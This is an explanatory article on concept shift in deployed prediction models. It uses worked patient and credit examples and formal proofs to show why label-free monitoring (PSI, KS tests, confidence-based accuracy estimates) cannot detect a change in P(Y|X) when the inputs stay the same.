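# Concept shift with unchanged inputs, and why monitoring without outcome labels misses it

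## What can change after deployment, and what a monitor without labels can read

A prediction model takes a description of a case, such as a patient's age and laboratory values or the amount and place of a card payment, and returns a score for an outcome that is not yet known. Its builders fit it to past cases with known outcomes, then use it on new ones. This works only while the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which tends to stop being true over months or years. Statisticians call this problem dataset shift or distribution shift. Concept shift is the type in which the link between the description and the outcome changes, so a patient with the same values now has a different chance of being ill. This can happen while the patients look the same as before, and the model then gets worse even though the distribution of its inputs and scores has not changed.

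Labels would reveal the concept shift. A label, or true outcome, is the verified answer for a case, such as a confirmed diagnosis, a proven fraud or a loan default. Labels often come late or never, so many operators use label-free monitoring, which tracks the model's inputs, scores and confidence instead.

### Three kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the label. P(X) describes how often each combination of input values turns up, and P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for a case with given inputs. Multiplied together they give the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which also splits the other way round:

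P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, build their taxonomy of shifts on this identity. They point out that a change in any of the four terms forces a change in at least one other, which is partly why the kinds of shift are easy to confuse.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which psychiatrists revise from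 time to time, and names for the same soft drink, which vary across the United States.

Covariate shift changes the input distribution P(X) by definition. Label shift changes it indirectly, because the patients are a mixture of ill and healthy people, and a different proportion of ill people produces a different mixture. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting shift in pre-trained models for tabular data, explains label shift this way. Concept shift can leave P(X) unchanged.

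The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Bayram and colleagues' table of terms lists concept drift, concept shift, conditional shift and real concept drift as names for a change in P(Y|X), and "actual drift" for the case where P(X) stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines concept drift as requiring an unchanged P(X). *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) deliberately drops that condition because several shifts can occur together in medicine. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) notes that some authors use "concept shift" for any abrupt change and "concept drift" for a continuous one. From here on, concept shift means any change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes, and pure concept shift means a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays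 exactly the same.

Under pure concept shift, the joint distribution of all the inputs stays the same, not just the distribution of each one. Age and blood pressure can each keep the same histogram while the correlation between them changes. Hinder and colleagues remark that people can hardly notice such a change without the help of a machine, and a monitor that keeps one histogram per feature will miss it too. A better monitor would find that change in the inputs, but pure concept shift leaves no evidence there.

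### A thousand patients

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients a month for some disease. It flags 200 and gives each a risk of 60%. The other 800 each get a risk of 5%. At first these risk estimates are accurate, since 120 of the flagged patients and 40 of the others have the disease. If a flag counts as the prediction "ill", the model is correct about 120 flagged patients and 760 unflagged ones, an accuracy of 88%.

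Then the true rate among the flagged patients falls to 30%, and nothing else happens.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Average predicted risk | 16% | 16% |
| Ill among the flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Ill among the others | 40 | 40 |
| Observed rate of disease | 16% | 10% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who are ill) | 60% | 30% |
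| Accuracy | 88% | 82% |

The first three rows need no labels, and they do not change. All the rows below them need labels, and all except the count of ill patients among the unflagged get worse or move away from the prediction. The model is no longer calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities no longer match observed frequencies. It predicts an average risk of 16%, but 10% of patients are ill. The fall in accuracy is more serious than it looks, because most patients are healthy and a rule that flagged nobody would also score well. Before the change, that rule would have been correct for about 84% of patients, four points behind the model. After the change, it is correct for about 90%, eight points ahead. The model also ranks patients less accurately. AUROC, the probability that it scores a random ill patient above a random healthy one (with ties counting half), drops from about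 0.83 to 0.72.

A label shift can lower the observed disease rate by the same amount, but unlike the shift in the first example, it also lowers the number of flags. Suppose the disease falls from 16% to 10% of patients, while ill and healthy patients each look as they did before. Out of 1,000 patients, the model used to flag 120 of the 160 who were ill and 80 of the 840 who were healthy. At the same rates, it now flags 75 of 100 ill patients and about 86 of 900 healthy ones, so the total falls from 200 to about 161. That drop gives someone watching the flags a reason to investigate.

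The same inputs can carry a different risk after deployment, and a common cause is a revised definition of the outcome. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for studying dataset shift, gives the example of sepsis criteria moving from SIRS, a list of signs of inflammation, to SOFA, a score for organ failure. A new treatment or other protection can also change outcomes for patients whose records at the time of prediction look the same as before. Wan and colleagues mention that vaccination altered how symptoms and images at admission relate to the severity of Covid-19. In finance, the usual cause is that fraudsters switch methods but keep their payments within the statistical profile of honest ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) treats this pattern as the central difficulty for fraud monitoring.

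### What there is to read without labels

A label-free monitor compares recent cases with a reference period, most often data from when the model was fitted. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, a preprint on credit and fraud models, Solozobov (2026) sorts the available signals into seven groups and gives a blind spot for each. Four of the groups need only a model's inputs and outputs.

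| Signal | What moves it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of each feature | Different kinds of cases coming in | Whether the difference matters for the outcome |
| Distribution of scores | A different mix of high-risk and low-risk cases | A changed outcome behind the same scores |
| Confidence or entropy of the predictions | More cases on which the model is unsure | Errors that the model makes with confidence |
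| Disagreement between two or more models | Cases on which the models differ | Errors that the models share |

Entropy here measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is highest at 50% and zero at complete certainty. The other groups on the list are counts from the surrounding process (rejection rates, the volume of manual reviews), early outcomes, and substitute labels from a second model. Early outcomes partly reveal the truth, so a monitor that has them is not strictly label-free.

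The preprint is too optimistic about disagreement between models. It describes concept drift as "surfac[ing]" in that disagreement when an operator runs several models. That can happen if someone has retrained one of the models on recent labels, or if the inputs have also changed. But two frozen models that receive the same mix of patients as last year will return the same pairs of answers, so they will disagree exactly as often. The distribution of their scores and confidence will also stay the same, because a frozen model computes both only from the inputs. The impossibility proofs start from this fact. Hinder and colleagues similarly say that only a change in P(X) can be detected without labels.

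### Two common statistics

Much of the practice comes from consumer lending, where banks use scorecards, simple models that turn a customer's attributes into a probability of default. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains why a bank would look at inputs. Suppose a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted risk of 5% over the next twelve months. It should see about five defaults, but it has to wait twelve months to count them. If the count is far from five, people with given attributes may have become more or less risky, which is concept shift, or the bank may now have different customers. Stability statistics are designed to detect a change in customers, not concept shift, and the review states that it is concerned only with the change in customers.

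The population stability index, or PSI, is the most widely used of them. The analyst divides a feature, or the score, into groups, such as income bands. Let qⱼ be the share of customers in group j when the builders made the model, and Pⱼ the share now. Then

PSI = Σⱼ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so one group's term can't cancel another's, and the index is zero only when every share is unchanged. In the usual reading, which du Pisanie and colleagues take from an older textbook, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and a value above 0.25 means a substantial one. Other practitioners use a cutoff of 0.2.

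Of the thousand patients, 20% are flagged and 80% are not. If the flagged share rose to 30%, the PSI would be 0.1 · ln(1.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.8/0.7), or about 0.05, which counts as no change. If the share doubled to 40%, the PSI would be 0.196, just under the stricter alarm line. The label shift described above, from 200 flags to 161, gives a PSI of 0.01. The PSI can therefore be quite insensitive even to changes in the shares it compares. After the concept shift, the shares are still 20% and 80%, so both logarithms are ln(1) = 0 and the PSI is zero.

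The cut-offs also don't depend on sample size or the number of groups. du Pisanie and colleagues report that the value chance alone would produce shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups, so 0.1 can be noise in one case and a real shift in another. If a group is empty in one period and occupied in the other, the index is infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a standard error for the PSI, which would allow a test with known error rates. It also compares the PSI with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that never exceeds ln 2 but is less sensitive.

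The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, or KS test, starts from cumulative distributions. For each value of a feature, take the share of cases at or below that value, once in the reference data and once in the recent data. The KS statistic D is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = maxₓ |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The test estimates how often a gap at least that large would arise by chance if the underlying distribution had not changed. It needs ordered values because it adds up shares from the lowest value to the highest. A bank can apply it to income, but it is poorly suited to the channel of an application (branch, website, telephone).

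The KS test has the opposite weakness to the PSI, because in large samples it flags changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half of 100,000 customers are men when the bank builds the scorecard, and 50.5% of another 100,000 are men when it reviews it. D is only 0.005, but the p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability at any usual level. The PSI for the same change is about 0.0001. Many banks rescore customers by the hundred thousand or the million each month, so a KS test will nearly always flag a change. Solozobov describes deployed supply-chain models for which every KS test was highly significant but none of the findings mattered to operations. On the thousand patients, the KS test does better than the PSI with the label shift, where the 39 missing flags amount to about three standard errors. With the concept shift, D and the PSI are both zero.

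*CredWise* (2026), which describes a system for assessing credit risk, compares loans from 2007 to 2016 with those from 2017 and 2018. For the share of revolving credit that borrowers were using, the PSI was 0.0967 in 2017, just under the lowest cut-off, and 0.3305 in 2018, well over the highest. The PSI for the interest rate doubled from 0.0741 to 0.1531, and most other features barely moved. The paper cautions that these figures alone do not establish that the model got worse, and it interprets them together with error rates on later loans. This caution is right because the PSI cannot distinguish a change in customers from a change in how they are measured. du Pisanie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a lender that enters the market and runs a credit check on the entire population for marketing. Everyone's count of recent enquiries goes up by one, so a scorecard that treats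 enquiries as a warning sign rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

The same review also mentions the opposite case, for collections scorecards, which predict who will repay overdue money. Inflation or higher interest rates can reduce people's ability to pay before the scorecard's attributes reflect any of the change, and until they do, the stability statistics show no shift.

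## Proofs that inputs alone cannot reveal the change

The PSI and the KS statistic were both zero after the concept shift in the thousand-patient example. No other statistic computed only from the inputs could have detected the shift either, and the proof is short.

### Two worlds with the same inputs

Next month, the share of the hospital's flagged patients who have the disease could stay at 60% or fall to 30%. If the inputs follow the same distribution in both cases, each combination of age, laboratory values and other inputs is as common in one as in the other, so the model flags about 200 patients in a thousand either way.

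An operator wants a rule that raises an alarm in the changed world and stays quiet in the unchanged one. The operator may use the labelled cases to which the builders fitted the model, the model itself, and as many new cases as the hospital can supply, but without their labels. The rule can be anything at all. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The labelled cases date from before the two worlds diverge, so they are the same in both.
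2. The new inputs follow P(X), which is the same in both.
3. The output of the rule depends only on the labelled cases, the model, the new inputs and perhaps some random numbers.
4. So the probability of an alarm is the same in both worlds.

An alarm in the unchanged world is a false alarm, and an alarm in the changed world is a correct one. The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate:

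P(alarm | changed world) = P(alarm | unchanged world)

A KS test on the inputs at the usual 5% level detects a pure concept shift 5% of the time. An operator who wants to detect it 90% of the time has to accept a 90% false alarm rate.

The argument holds for any sample size, so a million patients are no better than a thousand, and it holds however sophisticated the rule is. The internal activations of a neural network are functions of the inputs, as are the confidence and disagreement of frozen models. So are the labels that a second model assigns, if that model reads the same inputs and nobody has updated it since the change.

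A monitor that sees only inputs can still appear to have detected a concept shift. If the input distribution stays the same and the operator runs an independent test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%, whether or not the concept shifts. Most concept shifts would therefore be followed by an alarm within a year, and a person reviewing the incident could easily credit the monitor. But the alarm was just as likely without the shift, so it shouldn't change the estimated odds that a shift has happened.

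The same reasoning applies to estimates of accuracy. The true accuracy is 88% in the unchanged world and 82% in the changed one. An estimate that uses only the inputs has the same distribution in both worlds, and the distances from any value to 88 and to 82 add up to at least six points. The estimate's average error must therefore be at least three points in one of the worlds. Always reporting 85%, without looking at any data, is off by three points in both, so no method that uses only the inputs can have a smaller worst-case average error.

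The gap between the two worlds can be much larger than six points. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which a classifier sorts pictures of cats and dogs, and every label flips while the pictures stay the same. A previously perfect classifier would then always be wrong, with no sign of it in the pictures.

The argument requires the whole stream of inputs to have the same distribution with or without the change, which can fail when outcomes leak into later inputs. If ill patients come back the next month with a diagnosis in their records, fewer such records will arrive in the changed world, and a monitor could detect the difference. This isn't really an exception, because those diagnoses are labels that arrive late.

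### Accuracy is identifiable only if the new risks are

The two worlds are one example, and a general result covers all shifts. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) ask when a model's accuracy after deployment is identifiable, meaning that the observable data determine it uniquely. If a quantity is not identifiable, no amount of data makes it possible to estimate. They call the distribution behind the training data the source and the distribution after deployment the target. They assume the estimator knows the source distribution p_s(x, y) and the distribution of target inputs p_t(x) exactly, whereas a real operator has only samples from them.

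Their Proposition 1, which makes no assumptions about the classifier, is that target accuracy is identifiable if and only if p_s(x, y) and p_t(x) uniquely determine p_t(y|x). If they do, anyone can compute the error of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose two candidates for p_t(y|x), A and B, both fit the available data. A classifier that predicts "healthy" wherever A gives a higher chance of illness than B does, and "ill" wherever A gives a lower one, makes more errors under A than under B, so the data cannot determine its accuracy.

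This proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two candidates, so it doesn't show that every concept shift changes the accuracy of every model. Suppose that, among the thousand patients, the number who are ill fell from 120 to 100 in the flagged group and from 40 to 20 in the other. The model would be right for 100 flagged patients and 780 others, so its accuracy would still be 88%, although the risk had changed in both groups.

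It follows from the proposition that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a case where the inputs do change and the operator doesn't know whether the cause is covariate shift or label shift. A version with only two input values is easy to check by hand.

Suppose a test gives a high result in 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. Half the source patients are ill, and the model predicts "ill" after a high result. It is right about 90% of the ill and 70% of the healthy, so its accuracy is 80%. After deployment, the share of high results drops from 60% to 42%, and no labels are available.

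| | Source | Target under covariate shift | Target under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High results | 60% | 42% | 42% |
| Ill among patients with a high result | 75% | 75% | 43% |
| Ill among patients with a low result | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3.4% |
| Ill among all patients | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 74% |

Under covariate shift, the risk of illness after each result stays the same, so the accuracy is 0.42 · 0.75 + 0.58 · 0.875, or about 82%. Under label shift, 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy patients still get a high result. The share of ill patients π must satisfy 0.9π + 0.3(1 − π) = 0.42, which gives π = 20%, and the accuracy is 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.8 · 0.7 = 74%. Accuracy has therefore either risen by about two points or fallen by six, and the 42% rate of high results is consistent with both.

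The original Example 1 has a continuous input. The inputs of each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mixture of the two curves changes between source and target. If the centres are at −1 and 1 and the weights go from 80:20 to 50:50, the best cut-off for the source is about 0.69, which classifies 88.8% of source inputs correctly. On the target, it classifies 84.9% correctly under covariate shift and 78.8% under label shift.

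Garg and colleagues claim that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is too strong. One term in their derivation has the wrong sign, and with the right sign the terms can cancel. For example, suppose the test is high in 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones, and half the source patients are ill. The accuracy is then 80% under both assumptions, for any share of high results from 20% to 80%. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

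Under pure concept shift, the covariate-shift and label-shift assumptions lead to the same wrong answer. If the inputs haven't changed, the covariate-shift assumption implies that nothing else has, and the label-shift assumption implies that 16% of the thousand patients are still ill. An estimator based on either assumption will report an accuracy of 88% after the change, when the true accuracy is 82%.

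*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) proves that unlabelled target inputs are also enough to identify the target under a wider family of shifts. The proof requires, among other things, that every outcome still occurs in the target and that the input distributions of the different outcomes are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted combination of the others. An operator can examine the independence condition on old labelled data, but unlabelled inputs can't confirm that the real shift belongs to the assumed family.

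The problem also affects prediction sets, which are lists of candidate answers that should contain the true one at a stated rate, such as 95%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers a guarantee that holds separately for each class. Its proof constructs two possible targets with the same inputs but different P(Y|X). In one of them, the share of a class that falls in a certain region exceeds the permitted error rate. Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs aren't enough to tell which target is the real one. A method can still protect against the worst case, but only by returning larger, less useful sets.

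### Learning a new model has the same limit

If a monitor can't measure the damage, an operator might skip the measurement and adapt the model to the new inputs. Domain adaptation is the task of using labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs to learn a predictor that works on the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make it possible:

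- The source and target inputs have similar distributions.
- Some classifier available to the learner has a low error on both.
- Covariate shift holds, so P(Y|X) is the same in both.

Earlier work had shown that similar input distributions and a classifier that performs well on both are enough together. Covariate shift plus only one of those two assumptions is not enough.

The proof for covariate shift with similar inputs again uses two worlds. Suppose many finely spaced points lie on a line. The source inputs are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target inputs are the even-numbered points. Any interval holds nearly the same share of both, so a comparison based on intervals finds almost no difference. The target labels are all 0 in one world and all 1 in the other. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no point occurs in both distributions. Any classifier's error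 rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so one of them is at least 50%. Any learner, with any sample sizes, therefore does no better than random guessing in at least one of the worlds, with probability at least 1/2.

The odd and even points are contrived, but the same difficulty is common in practice. Hardly any two patients have identical records, so the same input almost never appears in both the old and the new data. Ben-David and colleagues make this point about any input space much larger than the samples. Assuming that P(Y|X) hasn't changed is then of little use unless we also assume that similar patients have similar risks.

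Their examples also show that re-weighting, a common remedy, can make predictions worse. Re-weighting means giving more weight to the old labelled cases that resemble the new inputs, then refitting the model. Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The source label is 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The learner must choose a cut-off and predict 1 below it and 0 above it.

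Without weights, the best cut-off is 0.7, so the model predicts 0 for every target case. With weights, only the source cases above 0.9 count, and the model predicts 1 for every target case. Re-weighting therefore reduces the target error from 100% to zero if the target labels are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have changed to 0. The learner receives identical data in both cases, so an operator who responds to an input alarm by re-weighting and refitting is assuming that P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

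These theorems concern worst-case guarantees. Ben-David and colleagues write that domain adaptation clearly works in practice, and they think researchers should look for assumptions that a domain expert could judge.

### How far accuracy can move

One limit does hold when the inputs stay the same. Write f(x) for the model's prediction on input x. Then

accuracy = Σₓ P(x) · P(Y = f(x) | x)

Under pure concept shift, P(x) and f(x) are fixed, so accuracy can change only through the last factor. For each x, that factor can't change by more than the total variation distance between the old and the new P(Y|x), which is the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is simply the change in risk. Averaging over the inputs gives

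|new accuracy − old accuracy| ≤ Σₓ P(x) · TV(x)

where TV(x) is the total variation distance at x. In the running example, the risk falls by 0.3 for the 20% of patients whom the model flags and doesn't change for the rest. The bound is 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.06, which is exactly the fall from 88% to 82%.

The bound is exact there because every change in risk lowers the model's accuracy. When the number of ill patients fell from 120 to 100 in the flagged group and from 40 to 20 in the other, the risks fell by 0.1 and 0.025. The bound is then 0.2 · 0.1 + 0.8 · 0.025 = 0.04, but the accuracy didn't change.

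Even when the bound on the change in accuracy is small, the model can also become much worse for a small group. If it flagged only 2% of patients and the share of them with the disease fell from 60% to zero, accuracy would fall by just 1.2 points, although every flag would be wrong. For precision, the relevant average covers only the flagged patients, and in the running example it is the full 0.3.

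*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves a more general version that also allows the inputs to change. The target error is at most the source error, plus a measure of how far the input distributions differ, plus the average difference between the old and new labelling functions. For the thousand patients, the bound is 0.12 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.18, which is again the true error.

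They then concentrate on the difference between the inputs, because they expect the difference in labelling to be small in practice. They may often be right, but the paper doesn't test this, and under pure concept shift only the labelling term grows. A second theorem in the paper replaces the labelling term with λ, the combined source and target error of the best single classifier. For the thousand patients, that classifier flags nobody and has errors of 16% before the shift and 10% after, so λ is 0.26. This limits the target error to 0.12 + 0.26 = 0.38, or 38%, which is more than twice the true 18%, and nobody can compute λ without target labels.

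So the bound helps only an operator who has outside reason to think the risks moved by no more than a certain amount. For example, a clinician might be confident that no group's risk has changed by more than ten points. If that is right, accuracy can't have changed by more than ten points either.

### What a detector would have to test

In *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023) refer to concept shift as real drift. They treat the date T of each case as a random variable, like the inputs X and the label Y. Their Theorem 1 states that there is no real drift if and only if Y is independent of T given X. In a medical setting without real drift, once you know a patient's inputs, the date gives no further information about whether the patient is ill.

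P(X) stays constant over time if and only if X is independent of T. A label-free monitor can test this condition because it has X and T for every case, but it can't test the condition in Theorem 1 without Y. Under pure concept shift, X is independent of T, but Y depends on T given X. As a corollary, Hinder and colleagues prove that the joint distribution of X and Y changes over time if and only if at least one of the two conditions fails.

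They define real drift as present when adding the date to the inputs improves the prediction of at least one bounded quantity that depends on the inputs and the label, such as whether the patient is ill or whether the model made an error. In the example of the thousand patients, suppose half the records come from before the change and half from after. For a flagged patient, the inputs alone give a risk of 45%, while the inputs and the date give 60% or 30%, depending on the period. Those two predictions are each 15 points from 45%, so their variance is 0.15² = 0.0225 for the 20% of patients with a flag. It is zero for the others, which makes the average 0.0045. Any average above zero means that concept shift has occurred, and computing it requires labels from both periods.

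The definition compares only inputs that occur in more than one period. If a type of patient appears for the first time after deployment, there is no old risk to compare with the new one, and the theorem counts this as a change in the inputs.

Testing for concept shift is hard even with labels. Hinder and colleagues cite a proof by Shah and Peters (2020) that no useful test of conditional independence works for all distributions, and they add that no detector based on model error can catch every real drift without false alarms.

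### The blind spot depends on what is recorded

The condition in Theorem 1 holds or fails for a given set of inputs, so it can fail for a short patient record and hold for a longer one. Suppose a new treatment reduces the risk of disease for a flagged patient from 60% to 20%, and doctors give it to 75% of flagged patients. The rate among all flagged patients becomes

0.25 · 60% + 0.75 · 20% = 30%

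which is exactly the fall in the running example. The risk of an untreated patient is still 60%. If the records don't include the treatment, P(Y|X) has halved for flagged patients and P(X) hasn't changed, so this is a pure concept shift and the two-worlds argument applies.

Now add a field for the treatment. It was empty for everyone before, and now 150 of the 1,000 patients have an entry. That is a change in the inputs, and a simple monitor will catch it. If 1% of patients had already received the treatment before the change, the PSI for this field would be about 0.40, well above the highest cut-off. If nobody had, the PSI would be infinite. The formula behind both versions is

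P(Y | X) = Σₜ P(Y | X, t) · P(t | X)

where t is the treatment status. The risk for each status is constant, and the share of patients with each status has changed. Whoever records t turns a concept shift into a covariate shift.

Detecting the change still doesn't reveal the model's new accuracy. Garg and colleagues' covariate-shift result applies only if every type of input in the target data also occurs in the source data. If nobody received the treatment before, the old labelled data contain no information about treated patients, so their risk could be 20% or 50%. The operator learns that the model has no evidence about 150 patients, which is a good reason to collect labels for them.

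Doctors may decide on the treatment after the model has made its prediction, so the model can't use the treatment as an input. A monitor that runs at the end of the month still can. Hospitals can handle a revised definition of the disease similarly by storing, with each diagnosis, the version of the criteria in force at the time.

Adding more fields has limits, however. If the operator added the date to the inputs, the inputs would shift with every concept shift, but they would also shift in months when nothing had happened. A new field is useful for monitoring only if it is usually stable and tends to change when outcomes do. Choosing such a field requires some idea of what might go wrong.

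### One feature at a time

A monitor with one histogram per feature misses changes in the correlation between features, but a joint test can find them. For example, if half the patients are high on age and half are high on blood pressure, the two histograms are the same whether or not these are the same patients.

| Age and blood pressure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | 40% | 10% |
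| Both low | 40% | 10% |
| High age, low pressure | 10% | 40% |
| Low age, high pressure | 10% | 40% |

Half the patients are still high on each feature, so the PSI and the KS statistic are zero for both. The PSI over the four combinations is 4 · 0.3 · ln 4, or about 1.66, which is very large. If the risk for each combination stays the same, this is a concept shift for a model that uses only age, but not for one that uses both features. For example, if the risk is 40% for patients who are high on both and 5% for everyone else, the risk among patients with high age falls from 33% to 12%, although the age distribution is unchanged.

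With many features, the number of combinations becomes too large for a table like this one. A common alternative is to train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove that the lowest error such a classifier can reach determines their measure of the difference between the two input distributions. In this example, the rule "new if exactly one feature is high" is correct 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The type of classifier matters, because a single straight line through the two features reaches at most 65%, by separating one corner from the other three. Under pure concept shift, no type of classifier can do better than guessing.

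### What the proofs leave open

These proofs all show that no label-free monitor can detect a change in P(Y|X) when P(X) stays the same, but they don't show how often such changes happen. Zhang and colleagues call the flipped cats and dogs a "pathological" case, and *A theory of learning from different domains* expects labelling to differ little between source and target. Both are judgements about what usually happens, and neither is backed by measurements.

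Assuming that P(X) stays exactly the same is also an idealisation. If P(X) changes slightly when P(Y|X) does, a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate, but by no more than the total variation distance between the distributions of the whole input sample before and after the shift. That distance grows with the number of cases, so a large bank will often get an alarm at about the time of a concept shift. It will get similar alarms in months when P(Y|X) is constant, and the size of the input change need not be related to the loss of accuracy.

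How useful a label-free monitor is therefore depends on how often concept shifts come with visible changes in the inputs. Let q be the share of concept shifts that do, w the chance that the monitor detects such a change in the inputs, and α its false-alarm rate. Then

share of concept shifts with an alarm = q · w + (1 − q) · α

Let q be the fraction of concept shifts in which the inputs also move. If a monitor raises an alarm for 90% of those shifts (w) and for 5% of the shifts in which the inputs stay the same (α), it raises an alarm for about 82% of all concept shifts when q is 0.9, and for about 14% when q is 0.1. The proofs establish that the alarm rate is α when the inputs stay the same. Estimating q requires collecting real shifts for which the labels eventually arrived and checking whether the inputs had moved as well.

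## What label-free accuracy estimates assume

Unlabelled inputs alone can't identify a model's accuracy, so every method that estimates accuracy from them must assume something about the shift. Garg and colleagues concede that their method must fail on some shifts for this reason. Many of these assumptions are reasonable, and when they hold, the estimates can be good. But for the thousand patients, every method gives the same accuracy estimate before and after the change.

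| Method | What has to hold | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model is calibrated on the new cases | 88% | 88% |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | A threshold fitted to old cases still cuts off the right share | 88% | 88% |
| Importance weighting | Covariate shift | 88% | 88% |
| Label-shift estimation | Label shift | 88% | 88% |
| Sparse joint shift | Only the labels and a few features shift | 88% | 88% |
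| True accuracy | | 88% | 82% |

### Average confidence

A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the answer it predicts. For the thousand patients, that is 60% for a flagged patient and 95% for an unflagged one. If the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its expected accuracy:

0.2 · 0.60 + 0.8 · 0.95 = 0.88

The estimate still works if the mix of patients changes but the risks don't. If the flagged share doubled to 40%, average confidence would fall to 0.4 · 0.60 + 0.6 · 0.95 = 81%, which would also be the true accuracy. After the concept shift, the model gives the same confidence to the same number of patients, so the average stays at 88% even though only 30% of the flags are now correct.

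*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses the same reasoning to estimate another measure, the F1-score, which combines precision with the share of actual positives that the model finds. For the thousand patients, the scores imply 120 correct flags, 80 false ones and 40 missed patients, so the estimated F1 is 0.67. After the change the estimate is still 0.67, but the true F1 is 0.40. The paper states that it assumes no concept drift, and it mentions preliminary experiments in which the estimates got worse under drift.

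Few models are calibrated when training ends. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on old labelled cases. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that many calibration methods lose this match after a shift. One reason is that confidence can match accuracy on average only because errors in different groups cancel out. A model that gave its flagged patients 52% confidence and the others 97% would also have an average confidence of 88%. If the flagged share then doubled, average confidence would be 79% and true accuracy 81%.

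Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, address this by calibrating each class separately and averaging several confidence scores. They tested the method on six image tasks in 6,572 settings, focusing on acquisition shifts, which are changes in how the images were taken, such as a new scanning protocol. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by over 50% on segmentation (outlining objects in an image). A new scanning protocol doesn't change the patient's disease, so these tests favour this type of estimator. Calibrating each class separately would not change the estimate for the thousand patients, because the model was already calibrated for both groups before the shift.

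### A threshold on confidence

Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC, doesn't need the confidence values to be accurate probabilities. Garg and colleagues compute a score s(x) from the model's output, either the confidence or the negative entropy. They then choose a threshold t so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases:

P_old(s(x) < t) = P_old(f(x) ≠ y)

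The estimated error after deployment is the share of new cases below the same threshold:

estimated error = P_new(s(x) < t)

The model got 120 of the thousand patients wrong before the change, so ATC sets t to leave 120 patients below it. Suppose the flagged patients' scores vary slightly around 60%. The 120 lowest scores then all belong to flagged patients. The model's actual errors were on 80 flagged patients and 40 others, so ATC matches the number of errors without identifying which patients the model got wrong. After the concept shift, 120 patients still score below t, and the estimate is still 88%.

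Because ATC matches only the total, it can also be wrong under covariate shift. If the flagged share doubled and the risks stayed the same, 240 patients would be below t, and ATC would estimate an accuracy of 76% when the true accuracy was 81%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the new data may need a different threshold, but they justify keeping the old one because ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods in their experiments.

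Later results are more mixed. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) compared several estimators on shifted datasets. On a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, average confidence missed the true accuracy by 4.8 points and ATC by 1.3. On Amazon reviews from a different mix of subpopulations, average confidence did better, with errors of 3.7 and 4.2 points on two test sets, against 5.9 and 5.8 for ATC.

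### Re-weighting the old cases

If covariate shift holds, the old labels are still valid, and only the mix of inputs needs correcting. Importance weighting gives each old labelled case the weight w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x) and takes the weighted error:

estimated error = average over old cases of w(x) · [f(x) ≠ y]

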